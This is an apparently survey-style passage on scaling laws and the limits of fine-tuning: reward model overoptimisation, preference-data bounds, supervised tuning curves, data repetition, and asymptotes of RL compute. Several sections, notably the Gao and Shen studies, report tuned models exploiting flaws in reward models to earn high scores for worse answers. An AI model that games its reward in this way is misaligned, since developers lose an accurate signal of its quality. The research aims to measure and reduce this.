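The constant a sets how fast true quality rises with distance, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, and falls to 1.16 at 60,000 samples. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

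Gao and colleagues discuss several reasons why a proxy can mislead. One is ordinary noise, which slows progress but can't reverse it. If a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of true quality. They attribute most of the reversal to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the tuned model will eventually write answers far longer than those for which this was true.

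More comparisons made the problem less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data. A control experiment showed that the improvement came from new information. Four passes through the same comparisons did not change the gold score, but one pass through four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

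A 6-billion-parameter language model started with higher gold scores than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but gained less from optimisation against the reward model. Both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. In this experiment, better pretraining raised the starting score but didn't let tuning go further before the reward model failed as a proxy.

Methods that skip the reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits models tuned directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

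### How gains grow with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They treat tuning as a selection problem, in which there is a large pool of possible answers and each answer has an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution. Without information about the rewards, a model gets the average. With information from comparisons, its expected gain over that average satisfies

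gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and K, the divergence budget, caps how far the tuned model may move from the base model. M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given answer in the pool suits the current prompt. A higher p makes judgments about one prompt more useful for others. The smaller of the two quantities in braces sets the limit.

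The first of the proof's two bounds on the gain comes from the divergence budget. To achieve a high average reward, the model must concentrate on answers in the upper tail of the normal distribution. The share of answers more than z standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly like exp(−z²/2), so confining the model to them requires a divergence of about z²/2. A budget of K therefore allows a gain of about √(2K) standard deviations. The formal argument uses a standard inequality relating averages to divergences, which gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Minimizing the right-hand side over t gives exactly σ√(2K).

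The second bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons contain no information about any other answer, and choosing one of those yields only the average reward. Of the compared answers, at most 2pM on average suit the current prompt. Even someone who knew their exact rewards could at best choose the one with the highest reward. The expected maximum of n normal draws is at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an answer with the average reward.

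Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to the bound. The developer compares every pair among about √(2M) answers to rank them completely, then chooses the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt, as far as the divergence budget permits. When both the budget and the data are large, the gain is at least about σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so the upper bound is at most about 1.4 times the guaranteed gain. The result has the same form when the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model.

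If 1% of answers suit a given prompt, the data half of the bound gives:

| Comparisons (M) | log(1 + 2pM) | Largest possible gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.47 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.26 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.45 |
| 10,000,000 | 12.2 | 4.94 |

Going from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises the bound from 3.26 to 4.45, or 37%. Doubling the bound from its value at 10,000 would take about 82 billion comparisons. Preference data has no fixed ceiling in this model, because the square root of a logarithm grows without limit, but further gains soon require impractically many comparisons. The increase from 3.26 to 4.45 is still worth something. If quality is normally distributed, about one answer in 1,800 is at least 3.26 standard deviations above average, and about one in 230,000 is at least 4.45 above.

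The middle column also shows that the divergence budget should grow in step with log(pM). A team that collects a million comparisons but keeps its budget at 5.3 can gain at most 3.26, the same as with 10,000 comparisons. Raising the budget to 9.9 with only 10,000 comparisons leaves that limit unchanged and risks overoptimisation.

The fall in true quality in Gao and colleagues' curves requires a reward model that is confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers. The bound alone doesn't explain the fall. In the construction that approaches the bound, the proxy gives each answer its expected true reward given the data, so a bigger budget never does harm and the gain levels off.

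To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. They drew 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and sampled 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter model. They grouped the answers into 300 pairs per prompt and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then chose the best of up to 8,192 sampled answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest gold score it reached at any number of samples.

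For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The pattern held for the larger proxies and when random noise flipped about a third of the labels. It also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n selection with an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights the sampled answers.

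This is good evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M. It is weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M, since log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than √(log M) when that proxy's labels were noisy. Statistical tests on the larger proxies with noiseless labels did favour √(log M). Under either form, the gain per comparison shrinks sharply as M grows.

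There are more serious reasons for caution. The judgments came from a reward model, which may not reproduce the ways real people disagree with each other. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers and never trained a language model against the proxy. They also chose all the comparisons in advance, so neither the theorem nor the experiment covers developers who use earlier results to decide what to label next. The number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, starting from only two in the smallest dataset, so some of the improvement may have come from a greater variety of prompts.

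The theory's independence assumption is also unrealistic, because a neural reward model is meant to generalise from answers it has seen to answers it hasn't. The theory represents all of that generalisation with a single number, p. The experiment suggests that real reward models follow a similar curve anyway, but it can't show that they do so for the reason given in the proof.

The bound limits only the gain over the base model's average answer. Pretraining a better base model raises that average without any new preference comparisons.

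### What rankings leave out

Aouad and colleagues' model is about the number of comparisons. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) consider a developer who has every possible comparison, with no errors. They find that tuning can still fall far short of the best result, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one answer is than another.

They picture a pretrained model as a set of "circuits", each a different way of answering, plus a routing rule that decides which circuit handles which question. Tuning can change only the routing. Their smallest example has three questions and three circuits, and a model too simple to tell the questions apart, so it must use one circuit for all of them. These values fit the example:

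| | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality on question 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Quality on question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Quality on question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total quality | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Ranking points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Circuit C is the best choice overall, although it never comes first on any question. Standard preference tuning picks circuit A. In this setting it is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter (here, each question) gives a candidate (a circuit) one point for every rival ranked below it. No algorithm that uses only the rankings can reliably pick the best circuit, because the same rankings can occur when A is the right choice. This would happen if circuit C's quality were 0.1 on every question instead of 0.9.

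The general theorem covers any pretrained model of this kind and any algorithm that learns only from rankings. For some goal, the tuned model is worse than the best possible routing by a factor at least on the order of the square root of the number of circuits. With 100 circuits, that is on the order of 10. The theorem assumes there are far more possible questions than circuits or internal representations, so the model can't learn a separate choice for each question.

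Noisy judgments can contain more information than perfect ones. If people follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, an answer that wins 95% of the time is better by a larger margin than one that wins 73% of the time, and a developer can recover the margins with enough repeated judgments. But this works only if the developer knows how noise relates to the strength of preference. Zhao and colleagues prove that if quality corresponds to the strength s in the original formula instead of the score r, the possible loss grows at least in proportion to the number of circuits.

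The researchers argue that this problem especially affects reasoning. A model that often goes back to check its work may do well across many problems, yet on any one problem a judge may prefer a shorter answer that happened to be right. For 50 reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that didn't, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to judge each pair. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. A language model's preferences are imperfect evidence about human annotators, but the result shows how comparisons could discourage a model from checking its work.

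The theorem is of limited use in deciding whether fine-tuning has a ceiling. It assumes that tuning only routes among existing circuits, which is close to the claim in dispute, so it can't be evidence for that claim. It is also a worst-case result, which shows that some goal causes a large loss but not that ordinary goals do. Limiting the loss may also require little extra data. If people also score a small number of answers, an existing voting method keeps the loss within a constant factor. The number of answers they need to score grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of circuits.

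This theorem and the √(log M) law do not conflict. Aouad and colleagues assume that a model can pick the best answer to each prompt separately, in which case it needs only a ranking of the answers. When a single strategy has to serve many prompts, the margins between answers also matter.

### More prompts and more samples

A cheap next step for a developer who has used up the available comparisons is to keep the reward model and run reinforcement learning on more prompts. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this at ByteDance in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding 5 million new prompts to an original set of 1 million. The added prompts did not improve performance, which peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

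On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the tuned model's answer above a reference answer that should have been hard to beat. The researchers read the highly rated answers and found many that were worse than the references and had exploited flaws in the reward model. They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores, where such exploitation was rarer. Together with an early emphasis on mathematics and programming, this selection raised the average score of their larger model (about 150 billion parameters) from 34.0 to 35.4 on the harder of two test sets. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts led to worse performance than keeping 10%.

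Shen and colleagues conclude that good training prompts are scarce. Their results also suggest that the scarcity depends on the reward model, so a prompt that is useless with one reward may be useful with a better one. A new prompt adds no human judgment, so it gives the model another place to exploit errors in the existing judgments. Scores kept improving throughout training when a program could check the answer. They improved until about step 2,800 when the reward model could compare an answer with a known correct one. When it could compare an answer only with the best of the model's earlier samples, scores improved until about step 2,100 and then fell.

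Sampling more answers per prompt can fail in a similar way. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to score between 5 and 200 answers to each prompt, paired the best with the worst, and tuned four models directly on the pairs. Sampling more answers did not reliably improve the models, and it made one of them steadily worse.

This plateau came mostly from the choice of pairs. Xiao and colleagues trained 84 models on different combinations of preferred and rejected answers and found that the rejected answer should be about two standard deviations below the average, not the very worst. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the best combination won 48.2% of its comparisons on a chat benchmark, about three points more than with the usual method. Drawing more samples did help, up to a point, when they chose the rejected answer from only five samples and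 the preferred one from all of them.

### Fresh comparisons on the tuned model's answers

Another option is to collect new judgments on the tuned model's answers. In offline training, all the comparisons use the original model's answers. In online training, which *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formalizes, the current model produces the answers for each new round of comparisons, and the reward model learns from all the judgments so far. The same divergence penalty can still keep the finished model close to the original.

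New comparisons of the tuned model's current answers put labels where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. If the tuned model has begun to write overlong answers, people now see them and can reject them. Choosing comparisons as the results come in can also reduce the number of labels needed. Finding the best of 1,000 answers to a prompt takes 499,500 comparisons if every pair is compared, but 999 in a knockout tournament with reliable judges. Preference data is still limited because people can only judge answers that the model writes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, therefore describes online preference tuning as mainly reshaping what a model already does and broadening it only a little.

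Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of repeated rounds. If a developer covers the total distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the final gain is

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

so the rounds add b·d·log k. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up across rounds. Under those assumptions the gains would never level off, since k rounds, each stopped at its own peak, would bring k times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues warned that the formula must fail once the steps become small enough.

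*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for tuning with a reward model. The language model had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. Each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions. The reward models became more accurate from round to round, and the severe collapse at high divergence in the first round disappeared. But for most methods the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

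The details of the procedure mattered a lot. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest batch or a sample of fixed size. Restarting each round from the original supervised model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest tuned model, the model overoptimised in the early rounds and never recovered, partly because its answers had lost their variety. Restarting avoids this but limits how far the model can move over many rounds.

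The experiment does not show that three rounds is a general limit. The second batch of 1,000 comparisons doubled the data, while the fourth added only a third. If the total gain grows with the logarithm or square root of the number of comparisons, equal batches will bring smaller and smaller improvements even when each is as informative as the last. The experiment was also tiny by commercial standards. According to Lambert, Meta collected the preference data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages.

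## Measured limits of supervised fine-tuning

Unlike preference comparisons, supervised fine-tuning examples can contain answers that the model would rarely or never have produced. Several groups have fitted curves to supervised runs, and all found that each additional example helps less than the one before. The curves are much less informative about where improvement ends.

### Pretraining measured in tuning data

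An early study of this kind expressed the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained networks of many sizes on code in the programming language Python. Some started from random weights, and others had first pretrained on English text. For each pretrained network, the researchers worked out how much extra Python a network of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to reach the same loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, it followed

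D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for tuning and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

With these constants, pretraining a 100-million-parameter model is equivalent to adding 250 million characters to a tuning set of 1 million. With 10 million characters of tuning data, this transferred amount, D_T, rises only to about 380 million. D_T is thus about 250 times the tuning data in the first case and 38 times in the second. Making the model 10 times larger multiplies D_T by 2.4, about as much as making the tuning set 100 times larger.

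Hernandez and colleagues also held the amount of Python fixed and made the networks larger. The networks trained from scratch soon stopped improving, while the pretrained ones kept improving, but more slowly. This supports the last step of the argument for a ceiling, that a developer with a fixed amount of tuning data can still gain by moving to a larger base model.

When there was plenty of Python data, pretraining on English could do harm. The smallest networks, with about a million parameters, reached a lower loss when trained on Python alone. The pretrained ones did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that would normally bring a network of that size close to its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, because the weights seemed stuck at values suited to English. They had not tuned the training settings for this case, and they warned that large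 models might behave differently. Their "fine-tuning" was also next-token prediction on raw code, closer to continued pretraining than to training on questions and answers.

### Model size against tuning data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, used ordinary pairs of inputs and outputs. They pretrained bilingual models with 1 to 16 billion parameters and tuned them on translation and summarisation, with up to 25 million examples. Their law for the loss after tuning is

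L = A / (X^α · D^β) + E

where D is the number of tuning examples and X is either the number of parameters or the number of pretraining tokens. When the researchers updated all the model's parameters, they obtained these exponents:

| Task | Model size | Pretraining data | Tuning data | Increase in tuning data that matches a doubling of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 11-fold |
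| English–Chinese translation | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 5-fold |
| Summarisation in four languages | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.087 | 7-fold |

The last column follows from the exponents. Doubling the model divides the reducible part of the loss by 2^α, and the tuning data must grow by a factor of 2^(α/β) to achieve the same reduction. Increasing model size helped most on every task. More pretraining data helped less, but Zhang and colleagues probably underestimated its effect because they measured it using unfinished checkpoints from a single run.

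The Chinchilla law adds the term for model size to the term for data, so a model of fixed size has its own loss floor. The fine-tuning law multiplies the two terms, so all model sizes share one floor, E, for a given task and tuning method. Taken literally, the fine-tuning law implies that enough tuning data would bring a 1-billion-parameter model to the same loss as a 16-billion-parameter one.

The measurements can't settle whether the ceiling depends on the base model. Zhang and colleagues fitted both a multiplicative law and an additive law, and only the additive law gives each model size its own loss floor. The multiplicative law predicted held-out results slightly better for translation, and the additive law did slightly better for summarisation.

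Methods that train fewer parameters leveled off much sooner. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For English–Chinese translation, doubling the examples cut the reducible loss by 9% with full tuning but by less than 2% with LoRA. Making the added matrices larger hardly helped, so a plateau with LoRA may reflect a limit of the method rather than the model.

These exponents are not universal. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) found that the best balance between pretraining and tuning data varied widely by subject. Extra pretraining lowered the loss on mathematics papers far more than extra tuning data did, but it brought no consistent benefit on the house cat genome.

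### A flat start

A loss curve can also look flat because the model has been tuned on too few examples. In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) tuned 30 models, with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on 200 to 1.6 million examples of translation, summarisation or general instructions. As the number of examples grew, the loss fell slowly at first, then faster, and then followed the usual power law. Earlier formulas can't reproduce the faster fall after a slow start, because their curves can't get steeper on logarithmic axes.

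Lin and colleagues' rectified law adds one quantity, the pre-learned data size D_l:

L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

D_l represents what the model already learned about the task in pretraining. While D^β is much smaller than D_l, new examples change their sum very little. If D_l is 100 and β is 0.5, then 200 examples remove 12% of the reducible loss, 1,000 remove 24%, 10,000 remove half and 1 million remove 91%. The rectified law has as many fitted constants as the law it replaced, but its average error was about a fifth as large (0.007 against 0.036).

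A team that sees little change after tuning on a few hundred examples may wrongly conclude that the base model has reached its limit, when more data could still improve it. Small trials were also a poor way to choose between base models, because the ranking after tuning on a small sample correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with the ranking after tuning on the full dataset.

### Whether a thousand examples are enough

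The LIMA experiment suggested that a thousand good examples are nearly all that a base model needs. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* also measured what further examples add, tuning Llama and Mistral models on progressively larger sets. Accuracy P followed P = a · D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples. For grade-school mathematics, the fitted curves for two Llama 3 models give:

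| Tuning examples | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 69% |
| 7,500 | 62% | 86% |

In mathematics, accuracy was still rising when the researchers ran out of training problems. On these curves, the smaller model needs about 2,500 examples to match the larger model's accuracy with 100. Ten times as many examples raised the smaller model's accuracy by more than a third in mathematics but by only about a tenth in programming.

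The researchers then used GPT-4o to classify the models' mistakes. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept declining up to the full dataset. This explains how a thousand examples could look sufficient. The paper also compared LIMA-style with task-specific tuning. The LIMA-style model solved only 14.7% of the mathematics problems, compared with 46.5% for the task-specific model. GPT-4o still preferred the LIMA-style model's answers 84% of the time, so relying on its preferences would have made tuning look complete when most of the answers were wrong.

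So about a thousand examples are enough to teach a style, but a skill clearly keeps improving with more. Those gains can't follow the power law indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The smaller model's curve would reach that level at about 250,000 examples, so it must bend before then. Each curve is also based on only a handful of dataset sizes, too few to rule out a bend soon after 7,500 examples.

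### Running out of examples

A developer who has used every example can train on them again, and at first this works almost as well as training on new data. But a language model has ample capacity to memorise a tuning set. The largest set that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used contained about 30 million bits, while their smallest model had 3 billion parameters. With more passes, the model begins to overfit, which means that it increasingly learns the particular examples instead of the task, and its loss on held-out examples stops falling and begins to rise.

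*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, the 2023 study of repeated text, described the falling value of each pass with a formula for effective data:

D_eff = U · [1 + R* · (1 − exp(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant. If R* is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique data, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. Under this formula, additional passes eventually stop helping, but they never make the model worse.

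Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that it does become harmful. They pretrained hundreds of models from scratch, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens and for up to 16 passes. Their simplest law counts repeated tokens as if they were new and then adds a penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U

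The data term flattens as R grows, but the penalty keeps rising, so the loss of any given model has a minimum. Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero puts it at

1 + R = [β·B·U^(1−β) / (P·N)]^(1/(1+β))

The best number of passes over the data rises with the amount of unique data and falls with model size. With β at 0.28, as in the Chinchilla law, doubling the unique data raises it by 48%, and doubling the model size lowers it by 42%.

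Lovelace and colleagues used a fuller version of their law to choose a model size and number of passes for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute. The resulting 2.2-billion-parameter model, trained for three passes, reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7. The older effective-data formula led to a 950-million-parameter model trained for seven passes, which reached 19.3. A developer with a fixed model can't choose its size but can change how it is trained. Strong weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, cut the penalty coefficient by about 70%.

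These were pretraining runs. For fine-tuning itself, the most direct measurement of the overfitting point comes from search engines. Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, studied models that turn queries and passages into vectors, so that a search system can find the passages closest to a query. They tuned five sizes of BERT, a language model from Google, on 5,000 to 320,000 matched queries and passages. Each run continued until the held-out loss had passed its minimum. Across the 35 combinations of model and dataset, that lowest loss was close to

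L_min = 100.3 · N^(−0.161) · U^(−0.206)

For a fixed model, doubling the number of unique examples lowers L_min, the lowest loss the model reaches, by 13%. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, affected how soon the model reached its minimum but hardly changed the minimum itself. For one of the models, changing the learning rate moved the lowest loss by about 0.02 on average, while changing the dataset size moved it by 0.66. When Fu and Zhan fitted the law only to small models and datasets, it predicted the results for the largest ones to within 6%.

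This is probably the clearest case of a measurable ceiling in supervised tuning. Given a model, a dataset and a standard recipe, there is a loss that further training won't improve on, and a developer can estimate it in advance. But this limit is specific to the dataset. The fitted law has no constant term, so within the range tested there was no sign that adding examples would stop lowering the minimum loss. The recipe matters too, since weight decay also lowered the minimum somewhat.

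Fu and Zhan could also predict how many update steps a model needed to reach the minimum. That number grew as U^0.92, almost in proportion to the dataset size, so the number of passes was nearly the same for small and large datasets. The number of passes fell as the model grew and doubled when the learning rate was halved. One mid-sized model took 4,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each on 40,000 pairs, or about 100 passes. Under Lovelace and colleagues' law, the recommended number for their pretraining runs was only two to six, so a pass count from one setting is a poor guide to another. The retrieval models, which learned to match texts rather than write them, were also tiny by current standards, with at most 86 million parameters outside their vocabulary tables.

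*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results from tuning models on long chains of thought, the written reasoning that leads up to an answer. With the number of updates held fixed, many passes over a small dataset substantially outperformed fewer passes over a larger one. This held across the models, benchmarks and data sources tested. The models memorised their training examples but still improved on new problems, and the paper leaves the reason as an open question.

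The choice of measure may partly explain this result. Held-out loss rises when a model gives low probability to one particular written solution, whereas a reasoning benchmark usually checks only the final answer. A model could become overconfident about wording, which raises its loss, while learning to work through problems more reliably. If so, stopping at the lowest held-out loss ends training too early. Extra examples may still help, because a developer with more compute could repeat a larger dataset too. But the result means that one pass through a reasoning dataset is a poor test of how much a model can learn from it.

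### Forgetting other skills

A tuned model can also reach a practical limit because it gets worse at other tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested how well their tuned models could still pick up a task from one or five examples in the prompt. Full tuning weakened this ability in most cases, and more tuning data often weakened it further. LoRA and another method that leaves the original weights frozen preserved most of it, but they also gained the least from additional data.

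Forgetting varied across skills, and tuning on English–German translation sometimes improved translation into German from languages absent from the tuning data. Skills closer to the tuning task seem more likely to benefit. For a developer who wants a single general assistant, the useful ceiling on one skill may be the point where improving it further harms other skills too much, even if the loss on that skill is still falling.

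### When longer pretraining makes tuning worse

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, reported a case in which scaling itself lowered performance after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, the same way on a public set of assistant conversations. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged three runs.

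The base model kept improving up to the last checkpoint, at 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, but the fine-tuned model did not. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about 2% lower on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. It performed at roughly the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, half as many.

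Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to growing fragility. In a separate experiment, they pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the same noise damaged its predictions of ordinary web text. Early in pretraining, the base model improved faster than its fragility grew. Later its fragility grew faster, and the loss with noise added began to rise. Tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, and with large learning rates even the loss on the tuning task eventually got worse.

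Smaller updates reduce the damage but also limit how much the model can learn from the tuning data. Whether the problem appears depends on the task. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, its score on that task kept rising with longer pretraining, while some of its other abilities declined.

The OLMo checkpoints came from a single run whose learning rate fell over time, so the later checkpoints differed in more than the number of tokens. The small experiments avoided this problem by having every model complete its own learning-rate schedule, and the effect remained. But those models are far smaller than anything in use, and the drop in OLMo-1B was only a few percent.

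The result conflicts with a simple reading of *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, in which better base models stayed better at every amount of tuning data. It is less of a problem for scaling in general, because Springer and colleagues lengthened pretraining without enlarging the model. At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B had seen about 3,000 tokens per parameter, about 150 times the Chinchilla study's recommended ratio of roughly 20. The researchers found no decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. A model of that size would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the ratio at which the smaller model got worse.

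## Measured limits of reinforcement learning runs

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model trains on new attempts that it writes at every step, so a fixed set of problems can stay useful for much longer than a fixed set of worked examples. Performance still levels off eventually, and researchers have begun to fit curves to estimate where.

### One step of group-based training

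Most of the runs described here use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a policy gradient method from DeepSeek, or a close relative. At each step, the model writes a group of answers to every problem in a batch, and an automatic check scores each answer. Training then compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer i has reward r_i, its advantage is

advantage_i = (r_i − m) / s

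where m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can change any token's probability.

With eight answers per problem and a reward of 1 or 0, the advantages are:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
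|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The simplest case of the base model barrier is a problem that the model never solves.

This arithmetic also explains how training uses up a fixed set of problems. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is 99% when p is 50%, 57% when p is 90% and only 8% when p is 99%. As training succeeds, more of the compute goes to groups from which the model learns nothing. Very hard problems waste compute in the same way, since a problem with a 1% success rate also gives a mixed group only 8% of the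 time. Larger groups help with these hard problems, and 64 answers raise the chance of a mixed group to 47%.

### A curve with an asymptote

The largest public study of how such runs level off is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding out 1,000 of them. Every 100 steps, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times. The average success rate R followed a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve:

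R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and C is the compute used so far. A is the asymptote, the success rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave an asymptote of 0.645, and the model followed that curve closely up to 100,000 GPU-hours. This is good evidence that the run was stable and predictable, but weaker evidence that an early fit can locate a ceiling. According to the fitted curve, the model had already made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000 hours, so the forecast covered only about 5% of the total gain. Repeating a smaller run three times gave an error margin of about 0.02 for the asymptote.

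The estimated ceiling depends heavily on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, A − D/C^B, to the long run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours and got an asymptote of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered this to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the actual run levelled off near 0.65. The two formulas become the same at high compute, so they disagree mainly because the early part of the run distorts the power law. Restricting the search to asymptotes between 0.45 and 0.80 helped the sigmoid fits somewhat.

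### What moves the asymptote

Some changes to the setup raised the asymptote by more than the error margin:

| Setup | Asymptote A | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger base model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

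Longer answers and larger batches slowed early training, so a team that compared only short runs would have rejected both. Scout, a much larger Meta model, overtook the smaller model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute that the smaller model used. This supports the idea that a better base model raises the ceiling on fine-tuning, although the two models probably differed in more than size.

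Technical details could matter nearly as much as the base model. The software that wrote the answers and the software that updated the model computed slightly different token probabilities. Using higher numerical precision in the final layer raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the loss function, dropping uniform groups from each batch, and permanently removing problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time also raised it. Different ways of scaling the advantages made little difference. Letting the model write answers continuously during training mainly saved time.

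Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into one recipe and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time every asymptote stayed within the error margin, and only the speed changed. Going back to the older loss function, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. A good recipe can apparently compensate for one poor choice. The results may also differ because the earlier tests lasted only about 4,000 GPU-hours. Some of those setups became unstable when they ran longer, so their asymptotes are less reliable.

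A measured ceiling applies to a particular training recipe as well as to the base model. A team with the precision problem could have measured 0.52, concluded that its base model could not improve further, and paid for a new pretraining run that it did not yet need. The ceiling also applies to a particular set of problems. One pass through them took roughly 1,500 GPU-hours in most of the smaller runs, so the long runs repeated the same problems many times. Khatri and colleagues did not test whether fresh mathematics problems would have raised the asymptote.

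### Asymptotes from shorter runs

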